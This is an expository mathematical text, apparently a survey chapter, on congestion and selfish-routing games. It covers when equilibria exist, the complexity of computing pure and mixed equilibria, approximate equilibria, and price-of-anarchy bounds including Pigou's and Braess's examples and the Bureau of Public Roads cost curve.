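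On a general network, differences in drivers' tastes can rule out an equilibrium even when all drivers have equal weight. We can show this by giving the car and lorry equal weight, using a substitution from Milchtaich's own example. When alone on a road, one driver has the travel time for load 1 and the other has the travel time for load 2. When they share a road, both have the travel time for load 3. Every entry in the table of travel times stays the same, so there is still no equilibrium.

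### Fleets that split their load

In a splittable game, each player controls a quantity of traffic and can divide it among routes in any proportions. If player i sends xᵢ over a facility with total load x, its cost there is xᵢ·c(x), and it tries to minimize the sum of these costs over all facilities. The model suits a freight company that can send its lorries by different routes or an internet provider that can divide its traffic among links, but not a single lorry or a data stream that must stay on one path.

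Pure equilibria exist in splittable games if every cost function is continuous, convex and never falls with load, like the fourth-power road function. Each player's cost is then a convex function of their own split, so any average of two best splits is also a best split. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem uses this condition to guarantee an equilibrium. The car and the lorry do not meet it because each must take a single route.

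A fleet also takes some account of congestion, because its vehicles delay one another. In Endriss's example, a total load of 10 is split between two roads, one that takes x minutes when its load is x and one that always takes 10. A single fleet would send half its vehicles along each road, which is optimal, for a total of 75 minutes. Two fleets of 5 would each put 10/3 on the first road, and the total would rise to 77.8. With ten fleets of 1 the total would be 91.7, and with infinitely many tiny drivers it would be 100.

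With affine costs the equilibrium is also essentially unique. The potential for weighted games works here too if we replace each player's weight on a facility by the amount they send over it:

Φ = Σ [ (a/2)(x² + Σ xᵢ²) + bx ], summed over every facility.

This function is convex, so any outcome that no player can improve is a global minimum. It is strictly convex on facilities where a > 0, so each xᵢ there has only one possible value. For other costs, uniqueness depends on the network. Orda, Rom and Shimkin proved uniqueness in 1993 for parallel links under convexity conditions, and Richman and Shimkin later characterised the networks that guarantee it. According to Milchtaich, these are broadly the networks with two routes and any number of extra links between the same two points, and chains of such networks.

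Roughgarden and Schoppmann (2015), in *Local smoothness and the price of anarchy in splittable congestion games*, characterise the worst loss for each class of cost functions. For affine costs, a short argument shows that an equilibrium costs at most 3/2 times the optimum. Let x and xᵢ be the loads in equilibrium and y and yᵢ those in the optimum. No player gains by shifting slightly from their equilibrium split towards their optimal one. Adding up these conditions over all players gives

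Σ x(ax + b) ≤ Σ [ y(ax + b) + a Σ xᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ) ],

where the outer sums run over facilities. Each xᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ) is at most yᵢ²/4, so together they come to at most y²/4 on each facility. Also, xy is at most x²/3 + 3y²/4. Substituting both, the right-hand side is at most a third of the equilibrium cost plus the whole optimal cost, so two thirds of the equilibrium cost is at most the optimal cost. Weighted players who cannot split their load can do worse, with a bound of about 2.62.

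## How hard is it to reach or compute an equilibrium?

If players in a congestion game switch one at a time to strategies that are better for themselves, they always reach a pure equilibrium, but it may take many switches. A game with thirty players and two strategies each has more than a billion outcomes, and the players can pass through a great many of them if most switches lower the potential by only a tiny fraction of its starting value.

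### A game that counts

In *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games*, Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking (2006) constructed a game whose players count in binary. Each digit has a player with one strategy for 0 and another for 1, plus a group of helpers. While a digit is changing from 0 to 1, its helpers briefly leave the facilities that stand for 0 in the lower digits. Those facilities then have less delay, so the players of the lower digits go back to 0 and start counting again. Every switch is a best reply for the player who makes it. With twenty digits, the players go through more than a million values, and each further digit doubles that number, while the number of players grows only with the square of the number of digits.

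Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, proved that some congestion games have starting outcomes from which every sequence of improvements leading to an equilibrium is exponentially long. Changing the order in which players move therefore does not always let them finish quickly, though it might help in this game.

### Searching for a local minimum

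A computer does not have to imitate the players, so it might find an equilibrium by a shortcut. Fabrikant and his co-authors showed that a shortcut is unlikely, using a class of problems called polynomial local search (PLS). In these problems, every candidate solution has a value and a set of neighbours, and the task is to find a candidate with no neighbour of lower value. A computer must be able to produce a first candidate, calculate any candidate's value, and find a neighbour of lower value or confirm that there is none, each in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the length of the problem's description.

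Finding a pure equilibrium is a local search problem. The candidates are the outcomes, the function to minimize is Rosenthal's potential, and two outcomes are neighbours if they differ in one player's strategy. A road network may have too many routes to list, but a shortest-path calculation finds a player's best one.

A problem is PLS-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in PLS. Nobody knows of such an algorithm, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Fabrikant and colleagues proved that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete for general congestion games and for network games in which players have different origins and destinations.

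Ackermann and colleagues give a simpler proof, which starts from the problem of dividing people into two teams. Each pair of people has a hostility score, and the goal is a division in which moving any one person would not increase the total hostility between the teams. This version of the maximum cut problem is PLS-complete. In the corresponding congestion game, each person chooses "in" or "out", and each pair has a facility that is free for a single user but costs each user the pair's hostility score if both use it. A person who chooses "in" uses the facilities of all their pairs, while one who chooses "out" uses a private facility that costs half the sum of that person's hostility scores.

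Suppose Ann's hostility is 4 towards Ben and 2 towards Cal, so going out costs her 3, half the total. If Ben is in and Cal is out, going in would cost her 4, so she goes out. This puts her on the opposite team from Ben, her worse enemy. Everyone else chooses the same way, so in equilibrium no player can improve the division by switching teams alone.

Ackermann and his co-authors turn this game into a road network using a grid of one-way streets. Player i's "in" route runs along row i and then down column i, and the "out" route is a direct road. Any two "in" routes cross at exactly one junction, which serves as the pair's facility.

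### One origin and one destination

Computing an equilibrium becomes easy when all players travel between the same two points and costs never fall with load. Fabrikant and his co-authors replace each road with n parallel copies, where n is the number of players. Each copy has room for one player, and the copies have costs c(1), c(2), ..., c(n). A minimum-cost flow of n units from the origin to the destination then gives an equilibrium, and computers can find such a flow in polynomial time.

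In the example with three drivers, the copies of the bridge cost 1, 2 and 3, those of road A cost 2, 4 and 6, and those of road B cost 3, 4 and 5. The drivers need all three copies of the bridge, which cost 6 in total. The cheapest three copies of the two roads cost 2, 3 and 4, which brings the total to 15, the lowest potential in the game. The copy that costs 4 can come from either road, and these two choices give the game's two pure equilibria.

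The method works because a minimum-cost flow uses the copies of a road in order of increasing cost, so k drivers on a road add c(1) + … + c(k) to the flow's cost, which is the road's term in Rosenthal's potential. All players must share an origin and a destination so that any unit of flow can be assigned to any player.

Giving all players the same strategies does not make an equilibrium easy to find if those strategies can be arbitrary sets of facilities. Fabrikant and his co-authors show this by starting with a game whose equilibria are hard to find. For each player, they add a new facility to all of that player's strategies, with no delay for one user and a very large delay for two or more. They then let every player choose from everyone's strategies. In equilibrium, exactly one player chooses from each original player's strategies, so finding an equilibrium is as hard in the new game as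 in the original.

Players may still take a long time to reach an equilibrium even when an algorithm can compute one quickly. Ackermann and his co-authors used a similar trick with access roads to prove that, even with one origin and one destination, there can be starting outcomes from which every sequence of best replies to an equilibrium is exponentially long. A navigation service that knew all the cost functions could compute an equilibrium and recommend it to drivers, who might take far too long to find one on their own.

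### One-for-one swaps

Selfish players do converge quickly if each player's strategies are the bases of a matroid. This means that for any two strategies X and Y, the player can swap any facility in X but not in Y for some facility in Y and get another allowed strategy. For example, suppose each player must run a job on any three of 20 servers. A player comparing servers 1, 2 and 3 with servers 3, 4 and 5 can swap server 1 for server 4 or 5 and still have three servers. Other examples are choosing a single facility and choosing a spanning tree, which is a set of links that connects all the points of a network without forming a loop.

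Ackermann and his co-authors proved that players in such a game reach an equilibrium after at most n²·m·r best replies, where n is the number of players, m the number of facilities and r the largest number of facilities in a strategy. For 100 players who each choose three of 20 servers, the bound is 600,000 best replies, although the game has more than 10³⁰⁵ outcomes.

To prove it, we list the cost of every facility at every load from lowest to highest and replace each cost with its position in the list. Equal costs share a position, so no position exceeds n·m. In a matroid, a switch to a best reply consists of one-for-one swaps of facilities. No swap raises the cost, and at least one lowers it, so the switch also lowers the potential computed from positions instead of costs. That potential is the sum of at most n·r positions, so it is at most n²·m·r, and it falls by at least 1 with each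 switch, however small the saving in cost.

Ranking the facilities is not enough when a player must compare one facility with two others, as a driver does when choosing between a direct road and a route of two roads. Ackermann et al. proved that, once we discard any strategy that contains another, such a comparison arises whenever the remaining strategies do not form a matroid. The binary counter can be built from players who face such comparisons, so the matroid property is the only condition on individual players' strategies that guarantees fast convergence no matter how players share the facilities.

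Even a small departure from it can make the problem hard. In one of their examples, each player connects three computers with a spanning tree, but the links run over a shared network where two links may use the same cable. Finding an equilibrium is then PLS-complete. Bilò and colleagues left open how hard it is to find an equilibrium when costs never fall as load rises and no strategy uses more than two facilities.

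### Settling for less than an exact equilibrium

In an α-approximate equilibrium, no player can reduce their cost by more than a factor of α by switching alone. If all three drivers take road A, each has a cost of 9 and could reduce it to 6, so this outcome is a 1.5-approximate equilibrium.

Settling for an approximate equilibrium does not make the problem easier in general. Skopalik and Vöcking, in *Inapproximability of Congestion Games*, proved that finding an α-approximate equilibrium is PLS-hard for any factor α computable in polynomial time, even if costs are positive and rise with load. Scheder and Tantow (2025), in *Lexicographic PLS-complete problems*, give a short proof with two strategies per player and at most four users per facility. A facility costs nothing until everyone who could use it does so, and then it costs 1, 1 + α, (1 + α)² or a higher power, depending on the facility.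 For α = 9, these costs are powers of 10. If a player's switch removes a cost of 1,000 and adds only smaller ones, the new cost is at most 111, which is less than a ninth of the old one. Every improvement in this game is that large, so every 9-approximate equilibrium is exact.

The costs in this proof jump from zero. Chien and Sinclair, in *Convergence to Approximate Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, assumed instead that one more user can multiply a facility's cost by at most a fixed factor, and that all players have the same set of strategies. They proved that players who move only for a relative saving of at least ε then reach an approximate equilibrium in a number of steps polynomial in n and 1/ε. Skopalik and Vöcking showed that this fails when players have different sets of strategies.

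*Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues, 2011) gave the first general algorithm for players with different sets of available strategies. With affine costs, it finds an outcome in which no player can reduce their cost by a factor of more than 2 + ε, for any ε > 0. The algorithm sorts players into blocks by the cost each would have if alone in the game, and starts with the most expensive block. Players in the current block move only if they can reduce their cost by a factor of slightly more than 2, while those in the next block move for almost any gain. When no player in either block can make such a move, the algorithm permanently fixes the strategies of the current block, and the next block becomes the current one.

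Later moves could disturb the equilibrium for players who can no longer respond. But the next block has already almost reached an equilibrium among its own players, and with affine costs the potential of such an outcome is at most about twice the minimum. In the block's own phase, each move must save more than half the mover's cost, and such moves can lower the potential only a little further. The block therefore moves little and hardly affects the players before it.

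Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi (2020), in *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games*, reduced the factor by having players respond to adjusted costs during the algorithm. This adjustment brings the potential closer to its minimum by the time players stop moving. An arbitrarily small ε is added to each factor in the table.

| Highest power of load in the costs | Best earlier factor | Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi |
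|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 20 | 8.60 |
| 4 | 111 | 27.46 |
| 5 | 571 | 98.14 |

These guarantees are weak for roads. With the engineers' fourth-power delay function, a factor of 27 would allow a driver to spend 27 minutes on a trip that could take one. The algorithms also need someone to tell players when to move and when to stop, and they require non-negative coefficients. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that if costs have the form ax + b and b may be negative, finding an approximate equilibrium is again PLS-complete for any approximation factor.

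A further problem with weighted games is that a pure equilibrium may not exist. *On the Complexity of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Congestion and Local-Effect Games* proves that it is strongly NP-hard to determine whether a weighted network game has one, so the problem is hard even when all the numbers in the game are small. But for polynomial costs of fixed degree, *Approximate pure nash equilibria in weighted congestion games* gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a constant-factor approximate equilibrium.

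### Mixed equilibria and gradient descent

Every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one, so finding some mixed equilibrium cannot be harder than finding a pure one and might be easier. Two arguments show that a mixed equilibrium must exist, and each places the problem in a different complexity class. Nash's proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which places the problem in PPAD, and Rosenthal's potential places it in PLS. Researchers believe that neither class contains the other, in which case a problem in both cannot be complete for either.

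Daskalakis and Papadimitriou introduced the class CLS, for continuous local search, in 2011 to capture problems of this kind. Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) that CLS consists of exactly the problems in both PPAD and PLS, and that these are the problems gradient descent can solve on a bounded domain. Gradient descent lowers a smooth function by repeatedly taking a small step in the direction of steepest descent, and it stops when no small step lowers the function further.

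Mixed strategies fit this description because each player's probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and the expected potential is a smooth function of them. A player's expected cost changes in proportion to the probability they shift from one strategy to another, so if a small shift does not help, a large one will not either. The points where gradient descent stops are therefore the mixed equilibria. Gradient descent finds a rough answer quickly, but each extra digit of precision multiplies the number of steps.

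Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, proved that finding a mixed equilibrium of a congestion game is CLS-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in CLS. Their construction uses interactions among five players at a time, and the strategies are not routes through a network. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, proved the same for network games, even if every road's travel time is proportional to its load.

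The proof starts from the CLS-complete problem of finding a point where gradient descent stops on a quadratic polynomial whose variables lie between 0 and 1. The goal is to make each variable a player's probability of choosing one of two strategies. When players interact in pairs, the expected potential contains products of two different players' probabilities but never the square of one, so the proof has to eliminate the squares. A natural idea is to make two copies, x and y, of each variable z and replace z² with xy.

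This alone does not work. The only stopping point of z² − z is z = ½. With copies, the polynomial becomes xy − (x + y)/2, which also has a stopping point at x = 1 and y = 0, where the copies disagree and neither value solves the original problem. Once the squares are removed, solutions made up of zeros and ones always exist, because they correspond to pure equilibria.

Anagnostides and his co-authors therefore add control variables, which give two ways to recover an answer. If some control variable is strictly between 0 and 1, the copies linked to it must agree, and their common values solve the original problem. If every control variable is 0 or 1, together they encode the solution to a separate local search over a fine grid of points, and that solution can be converted into an answer.

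The new polynomial is the potential of a game in which each player has two strategies and players interact in pairs. A version of Ackermann's grid turns this game into a road network, where each player has two sensible routes and the routes of different players cross once. The grid needs some roads with nearly constant travel times, but each road's travel time must be proportional to its load. The proof therefore fills those roads with extra drivers who have no other route, so that one more car barely changes the travel time.

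### What hardness means for drivers

Babichenko and Rubinstein argue that if algorithms designed to find an equilibrium cannot do so, we can hardly expect selfish players to converge to one. A computer can simulate drivers who adjust their routes from day to day by simple rules. If such drivers always reached an exact equilibrium quickly, the simulation would be a fast algorithm for finding one, and probably no such algorithm exists. So the existence of an equilibrium is not enough to justify a traffic model that assumes drivers are in one.

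However, the hardness results concern exact equilibria, or equilibria up to a constant factor, in the worst possible game. Suppose a million drivers start with trips of at most an hour, change routes one at a time, and switch only to save at least a minute. When travel times rise with traffic, the potential is at most the total travel time, so it starts at no more than 60 million minutes. Each switch lowers it by at least one minute. The drivers can therefore make at most 60 million switches, an average of 60 each, before nobody can save a full minute. This argument does not give a useful bound for the games in which approximate equilibria are hard to compute, because delays in those games range from tiny to enormous, and a player with a tiny delay may switch for a saving that is negligible beside the delays of others. Computational hardness is not what would keep a city's traffic from settling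 down, but the calculation does not prove that it settles, because real drivers change routes simultaneously and face different traffic every day.

The hard games also depend on finely tuned numbers. *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (Giannakopoulos, 2023) adds independent random noise to every facility's cost at every load. If players move only when they can reduce their cost by a factor of more than 1 + ε, they reach an approximate equilibrium in roughly φn²m³/ε expected steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, where φ is larger when the noise is smaller. This holds from any starting outcome and for any order of moves. Noise on a real road is unlikely to be independent from one load to the next, but Giannakopoulos proves a similar bound for polynomial costs of fixed degree. For exact equilibria, *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022) proves that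 improvements end in polynomial expected time, but only covers a restricted class of games, which is PLS-complete without noise.

Hardness also depends on each driver being indivisible. In a nonatomic game, the equilibrium minimizes a convex function, so standard optimization methods can compute it efficiently even when drivers have many different origins and destinations. Small departures from equilibrium also have a limited effect on total travel time in these games. For polynomial costs of degree d, an earlier version of *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (2026) showed that the social cost of an ε-approximate equilibrium differs from that of an exact one by at most a proportion of order √(dε).

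## How much is lost when each driver is a tiny part of the traffic?

The loss from selfish routing is easier to calculate in a nonatomic game, where traffic is modeled as a fluid, than in a game with finitely many players. If travel times are affine functions of load, total travel time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the optimum, however large the network. Steeper travel-time functions allow larger losses, but mostly when traffic is neither very light nor very heavy.

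### Wardrop's condition and Beckmann's function

In a nonatomic routing game, each origin-destination pair has a fixed amount of traffic, called its demand, which can split among the pair's routes in any proportions. Each road e has a cost function cₑ that is continuous, non-negative, and never decreasing in load. The social cost is the total travel time, C(x) = Σ xₑcₑ(xₑ), where xₑ is the load on road e.

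In a Wardrop equilibrium, all used routes between the same origin and destination take equally long, and no unused route is faster. The social cost is therefore each origin-destination pair's demand times its travel time, summed over all pairs.

Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten showed that the equilibria are exactly the outcomes that minimize the function

Φ(x) = Σ ∫ cₑ(t) dt, with t running from 0 to xₑ, summed over every road e.

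This is the continuous version of Rosenthal's potential. If a small amount ε of traffic moves from route P to route Q, Φ changes by about ε times the amount by which Q's travel time exceeds P's. At a minimum of Φ no such move can lower it, so no used route is slower than an alternative, which is Wardrop's condition. Conversely, every equilibrium is a minimum. Travel times never fall as traffic increases, so each integral in Φ is convex, and so is Φ itself. An outcome where no small shift of traffic can lower Φ therefore has the lowest possible Φ.

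Convexity also explains why all equilibria have the same social cost, as *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) shows. If two outcomes both minimize Φ, any average of them must too, which is possible only if each road's integral is a straight line between its two loads. The road's travel time is therefore constant between those loads, so each road, and hence each trip, takes the same time in both equilibria. The loads may still differ. If two parallel roads always take 10 minutes each, any split of traffic between them is an equilibrium. When travel times strictly increase with load, the load on each road is unique, but *Prices of Anarchy and Stability* (Hoefer, 2019) points out that the traffic on each route may not be.

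All of this also holds for facilities other than roads. *Zeroth-Order Stackelberg Control in Combinatorial Congestion Games* (2026) states the same equivalence for strategies that are more general sets of facilities.

Selfish drivers thus minimize Φ instead of total travel time. On a road with cost ax + b, Φ counts ax²/2 + bx, while the total travel time is ax² + bx, so Φ includes only half of the congestion. This already limits the loss. With affine costs, the total travel time lies between Φ and 2Φ, so if x is an equilibrium and y an optimum,

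C(x) ≤ 2Φ(x) ≤ 2Φ(y) ≤ 2C(y).

Total travel time at equilibrium is therefore at most twice the optimum. For delay functions that are polynomials of degree p with non-negative coefficients, the same argument gives a factor of p + 1. Both bounds are higher than the worst loss that can occur.

### Pigou's two roads

The modern version of Pigou's example has one unit of traffic and two parallel roads. One road always takes 1 hour, and the other takes x hours at load x. The second road never takes more than an hour, even with everyone on it, so all traffic uses it in equilibrium and the social cost is 1.

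If a planner sends an amount y along the second road, the total travel time is y² + (1 − y), which has a minimum of ¾ at y = ½. Half the drivers still take an hour and the other half now take 30 minutes, so no one is worse off. The price of anarchy is 1 ÷ ¾ = 4/3. Endriss's ten drivers, whose total time could rise from 75 minutes to 100, used an atomic version of the same network.

When one more driver joins a road with load x, their own trip takes time c(x), and they add a total delay of x·c′(x) to the other drivers' trips, where c′ is the slope of c. A toll equal to the delay they cause others can restore the optimum. On Pigou's second road at full load, the driver's own travel time equals the delay they cause others, so each driver bears only half of the total time their choice adds.

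### Braess's free link

In 1968 Dietrich Braess found a network in which a new road makes every trip longer. One unit of traffic travels from s to t, through either v or w. The roads from s to v and from w to t take x hours when x units of traffic use them. The roads from v to t and from s to w always take 1 hour. Before the new road is added, traffic splits evenly between the two routes and every trip takes ½ + 1 = 1½ hours. This split is also optimal.

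Suppose the city now opens a link from v to w that takes no time. Driving from s to w through v takes at most an hour, so the direct road from s to w is never faster. Driving from v to t through w also takes at most an hour, so the direct road from v to t is never faster either. All traffic therefore goes from s to v to w to t, and every trip takes 2 hours. A driver who switched back to one of the old routes would still take 2 hours, because the road it shares with the new route now carries all the traffic.

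The optimum is still 1½ hours, since a planner cannot use the link to save time. The price of anarchy rises from 1 to 4/3, the same as in Pigou's example.

Cohen and Horowitz built a mechanical version in which a weight hangs from a network of springs and strings. Cutting one taut string makes the weight rise, just as closing the link shortens every trip. Roughgarden and Tardos use their traffic bound to show that no set of cuts can reduce the distance between the support and the weight by more than a quarter.

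If all traffic has the same origin and destination, closing roads cannot reduce travel time by a factor greater than the price of anarchy, because any routing possible after the closure was also possible before it. When the travel time on each road is an affine function of its traffic, the largest possible factor is therefore 4/3. For steeper functions, Roughgarden (2007) reports in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* that closing one road can reduce travel time by a factor of up to 2, and closing k roads by a factor of up to k + 1. In some networks with two pairs of origins and destinations, adding a single road increases travel times by an amount that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

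### Why the loss stops at 4/3

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that with affine costs the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 on every network, with any number of origins and destinations. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses later found a shorter proof, which Hoefer presents line by line. Let x be the equilibrium loads and y the loads in any other outcome, such as the optimum.

Suppose we fix the travel time of each road at its equilibrium value c(x), whatever the traffic does. In equilibrium every driver is already on a quickest route at these times, so no other outcome can have a lower total:

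Σ x·c(x) ≤ Σ y·c(x), summed over every road.

Mathematicians call this a variational inequality, and Roughgarden credits it to Smith. Its right-hand side mixes the loads of one outcome with the travel times of the other. To separate them, we write

y·c(x) = y·c(y) + y·[c(x) − c(y)].

The first term on the right is the road's contribution to C(y). For an affine cost ax + b, the second term is a·y(x − y). The product y(x − y) is largest when y is half of x, so the term is at most ax²/4, which is at most a quarter of x(ax + b). Adding up all roads gives

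C(x) ≤ C(y) + ¼·C(x),

so ¾·C(x) ≤ C(y), and the equilibrium costs at most 4/3 of the optimum.

In Pigou's example, all of these inequalities are equalities. With travel times fixed at their equilibrium values, both roads take an hour, so moving drivers between them doesn't change the total travel time. The optimum puts exactly half of the equilibrium load on the congestible road, and that road has no fixed time b to make the loss a smaller fraction of the total travel time.

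The original proof by Roughgarden and Tardos builds up the optimum in two halves. Halving all the equilibrium loads gives an optimum for half the demand, because an extra driver at load x/2 adds 2a(x/2) + b to the total travel time, which equals ax + b, the travel time in equilibrium. The total travel time for this first half of the traffic is at least a quarter of C(x). Each additional driver then adds at least as much as a trip takes in equilibrium, so the second half adds at least half of C(x). The total travel time at the optimum is therefore at least three quarters of C(x).

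### Why a complicated network is no worse

Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, proved that two parallel roads are already the worst case for a very wide range of cost functions. With the same cost functions, the worst-case loss is no larger in a city, even though drivers on thousands of different trips get in one another's way.

For any cost function c and load x, we can build a version of Pigou's network with demand x, where one road has cost function c and the other has constant cost c(x). In equilibrium all traffic can use the first road, at a total cost of x·c(x). If a planner leaves only y on that road, the total becomes y·c(y) + (x − y)·c(x). Let α be the largest possible ratio of the equilibrium total to the planner's total, over all loads x and y and all allowed cost functions. For affine functions, α = 4/3.

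Now take a road in any network, with load x in equilibrium and y in the optimum. By the definition of α,

y·c(y) + (x − y)·c(x) ≥ x·c(x)/α.

This also holds when y is larger than x, since costs never fall with load. The terms (x − y)·c(x) sum to zero or less over all roads by the variational inequality. Adding up the inequality over all roads therefore gives C(y) ≥ C(x)/α, so no network has a price of anarchy above α.

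The proof works because traffic that leaves a crowded road must take another route, and at equilibrium travel times no other route is faster. The best alternative a planner can hope for takes equally long and doesn't slow down as traffic arrives. Pigou's fixed-time road already meets this description, so a larger network can offer more alternatives but no better ones.

The two-road result assumes that fixed-time roads are allowed. If they are not, Roughgarden can often replace one with many parallel roads, each of which gets so little traffic that it stays almost as fast as when empty. This is impossible if every road's travel time is proportional to its load, because an empty road then takes no time. In that case Φ is half the total travel time, so the equilibrium is optimal and the price of anarchy is 1 instead of 4/3.

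### Steeper costs and the engineers' curve

The loss can be greater if travel time rises more sharply. Suppose the congestible road in Pigou's example takes xᵖ hours instead of x. All traffic still uses it in equilibrium, at a cost of 1. If a planner sends y along it, the total is

y^(p+1) + 1 − y.

The slope of this expression is zero when (p + 1)yᵖ = 1, so the best choice is y = (p + 1)^(−1/p). The congestible road then takes yᵖ = 1/(p + 1) hours, and the total is y/(p + 1) + 1 − y, or 1 − p(p + 1)^(−(p+1)/p). The price of anarchy is therefore

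1 / (1 − p(p + 1)^(−(p+1)/p)).

| Power p | Share of traffic on the congestible road in the optimum | Optimal cost | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.750 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 58% | 0.615 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.528 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 67% | 0.465 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 79% | 0.285 | 3.51 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.055 | 18.3 |

At p = 4, a planner who moves a third of the drivers to the fixed-time road cuts everyone else's trip from an hour to 12 minutes. As p grows, moving fewer and fewer drivers is enough to reduce the others' trip to almost nothing. The ratio grows without limit, roughly like p/ln p.

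Roughgarden proved that these are the worst ratios for all polynomials of degree at most p with non-negative coefficients. Combining several powers in one cost function doesn't make the worst ratio any higher, because a road that takes 1 + x + x⁴ minutes is equivalent to three roads in a row that take 1, x and x⁴ minutes.

The case p = 4 matters most for traffic because of the Bureau of Public Roads curve, which gives a road's travel time as a + b·x^d when it carries traffic x, where a is the time on an empty road and d is usually 4. Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017) call the d = 4 version the "golden standard" for urban networks in *When is selfish routing bad?*. With this curve, total travel time under selfish routing is therefore at most 2.15 times the optimum.

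The loss comes close to that limit only under extreme congestion, since the worst case has a road that takes no time when empty. Suppose that no road takes more than twice as long in equilibrium as when empty. Then bx⁴ is at most half of each road's equilibrium travel time c(x). In the short proof of the 4/3 bound, the term y·[c(x) − c(y)] becomes y·b(x⁴ − y⁴), which is at most 0.535·bx⁵ and so at most 0.267 of x·c(x). The price of anarchy is therefore at most 1/(1 − 0.267), or about 1.37. For affine travel times, the same assumption gives a limit of 8/7.

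Some cost functions are steeper than any polynomial. A simple queue that can serve u packets per second has an average delay of 1/(u − x), which goes to infinity as the load x approaches u. If total traffic is at most R and every link has capacity at least u > R, Roughgarden shows that the price of anarchy is at most ½(1 + √(u/(u − R))). This bound is 1.5 when R is 75% of u and 5.5 when R is 99% of u.

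### Selfish routing against twice the traffic

Because the price of anarchy can be arbitrarily large if the cost functions are unrestricted, Roughgarden and Tardos also compared the equilibrium with the optimal routing of twice as much traffic. They proved that, in any network and however steep the cost functions are, the total cost at equilibrium is no higher than the total cost of that routing.

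Let x be the equilibrium loads and y the loads of any outcome in which every pair has twice its original demand. On each road,

y·c(x) ≤ y·c(y) + x·c(x).

If y is at least x, this holds because c(x) ≤ c(y). If y is smaller than x, it holds because y·c(x) ≤ x·c(x). Summed over all roads, the right-hand side is at most C(y) + C(x). The left-hand side is the cost of sending twice the traffic at equilibrium travel times, which is at least 2C(x) because no route is faster than those already in use. Therefore 2C(x) ≤ C(y) + C(x), so C(x) ≤ C(y).

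In Pigou's network with a very large p, the planner can send almost one unit of traffic along the congestible road with almost no travel time. With a demand of 2, the remaining traffic, slightly more than one unit, takes the fixed-time road for an hour. The total travel time is about 1, the same as at equilibrium with a demand of 1, so the theorem would fail for any factor smaller than 2. More generally, the total travel time at equilibrium is at most 1/γ times the optimum for 1 + γ times the traffic.

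Equivalently, if we replace each cost function c(x) by c(x/2)/2, the total cost of the new equilibrium is no more than that of the old optimum for the same traffic. For the queue, this changes the delay from 1/(u − x) to 1/(2u − x), the delay of a link with twice the capacity. A network operator can therefore do at least as well by doubling every link's capacity as by controlling all routes.

The guarantee is weaker for roads. Doubling the number of lanes might change the travel time from c(x) to c(x/2), but it doesn't halve the time on an empty road. Without that extra factor of ½, the theorem shows only that the total travel time at the new equilibrium is at most twice the old optimum.

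### Very light and very heavy traffic

The price of anarchy is high only for certain amounts of traffic on certain roads. As demand grows in Pigou's original example, where the roads take 1 and x hours, the price of anarchy rises from 1 and then falls back toward 1.

| Demand | Equilibrium cost | Optimal cost | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.5 | 1.125 |
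| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.143 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.75 | 1.026 |

Up to a demand of 0.5, a planner would also send everyone along the congestible road. Above a demand of 1, the congestible road is as slow as the fixed-time road in equilibrium, so all further traffic takes the fixed-time road, as it would in the optimum. The total waste therefore stays at 0.25 while total travel time keeps growing.

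The peak comes at a demand of 1, just as drivers start to use the fixed-time road. Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2019), in *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, prove that with affine costs the ratio can peak only at demands where the set of used routes changes. The number of such demands is finite but can be exponential in the size of the network. *Phase Transitions of the Price-of-Anarchy Function in Multi-Commodity Routing Games* (2023) gives known examples of networks where a tiny increase in demand replaces every used route but hardly changes the load on each road.

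Studies of real road networks had found a similar rise and fall, and Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues investigated whether it was a general law. They proved that with polynomial costs, the price of anarchy tends to 1 as total demand goes to zero or to infinity. This holds for any network with any number of origin-destination pairs, as long as each pair's share of total demand stays fixed.

If every road follows the Bureau of Public Roads curve with the same power d, little is lost in very heavy traffic. The time a on an empty road becomes negligible, so travel time is close to b·x^d and total travel time is almost exactly d + 1 times Φ. Drivers' choices minimize Φ, so they nearly minimize total travel time as well. In very light traffic, both the drivers and the planner use only the routes that are fastest when empty. If each pair of origin and destination has just one such route, the price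 of anarchy is exactly 1 below some level of demand.

For other cost functions, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues need two conditions, stated in terms of a benchmark function g. First, g(tx)/g(t) must approach a finite, non-zero limit for every x > 0 as t goes to infinity (or to zero, for light traffic), as it does for all polynomials. The ratio of each road's cost to g must also approach a limit, which may be zero or infinite. Second, the network must be "tight", meaning that every pair has a route whose cost grows no faster than g, and that for at least one pair the best route's cost grows at the same rate as g.

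Even when road costs are smooth and convex, the price of anarchy may not approach 1 as demand grows. Colini-Baldeschi et al. give an example with three parallel roads whose costs are x^d, x^d·[1 + ½ sin(log x)] and x^d·[1 + ½ cos(log x)], where d is at least 2. The roads' relative speeds keep changing however light or heavy the traffic becomes. As demand grows, the price of anarchy keeps oscillating between two values, both above 1.

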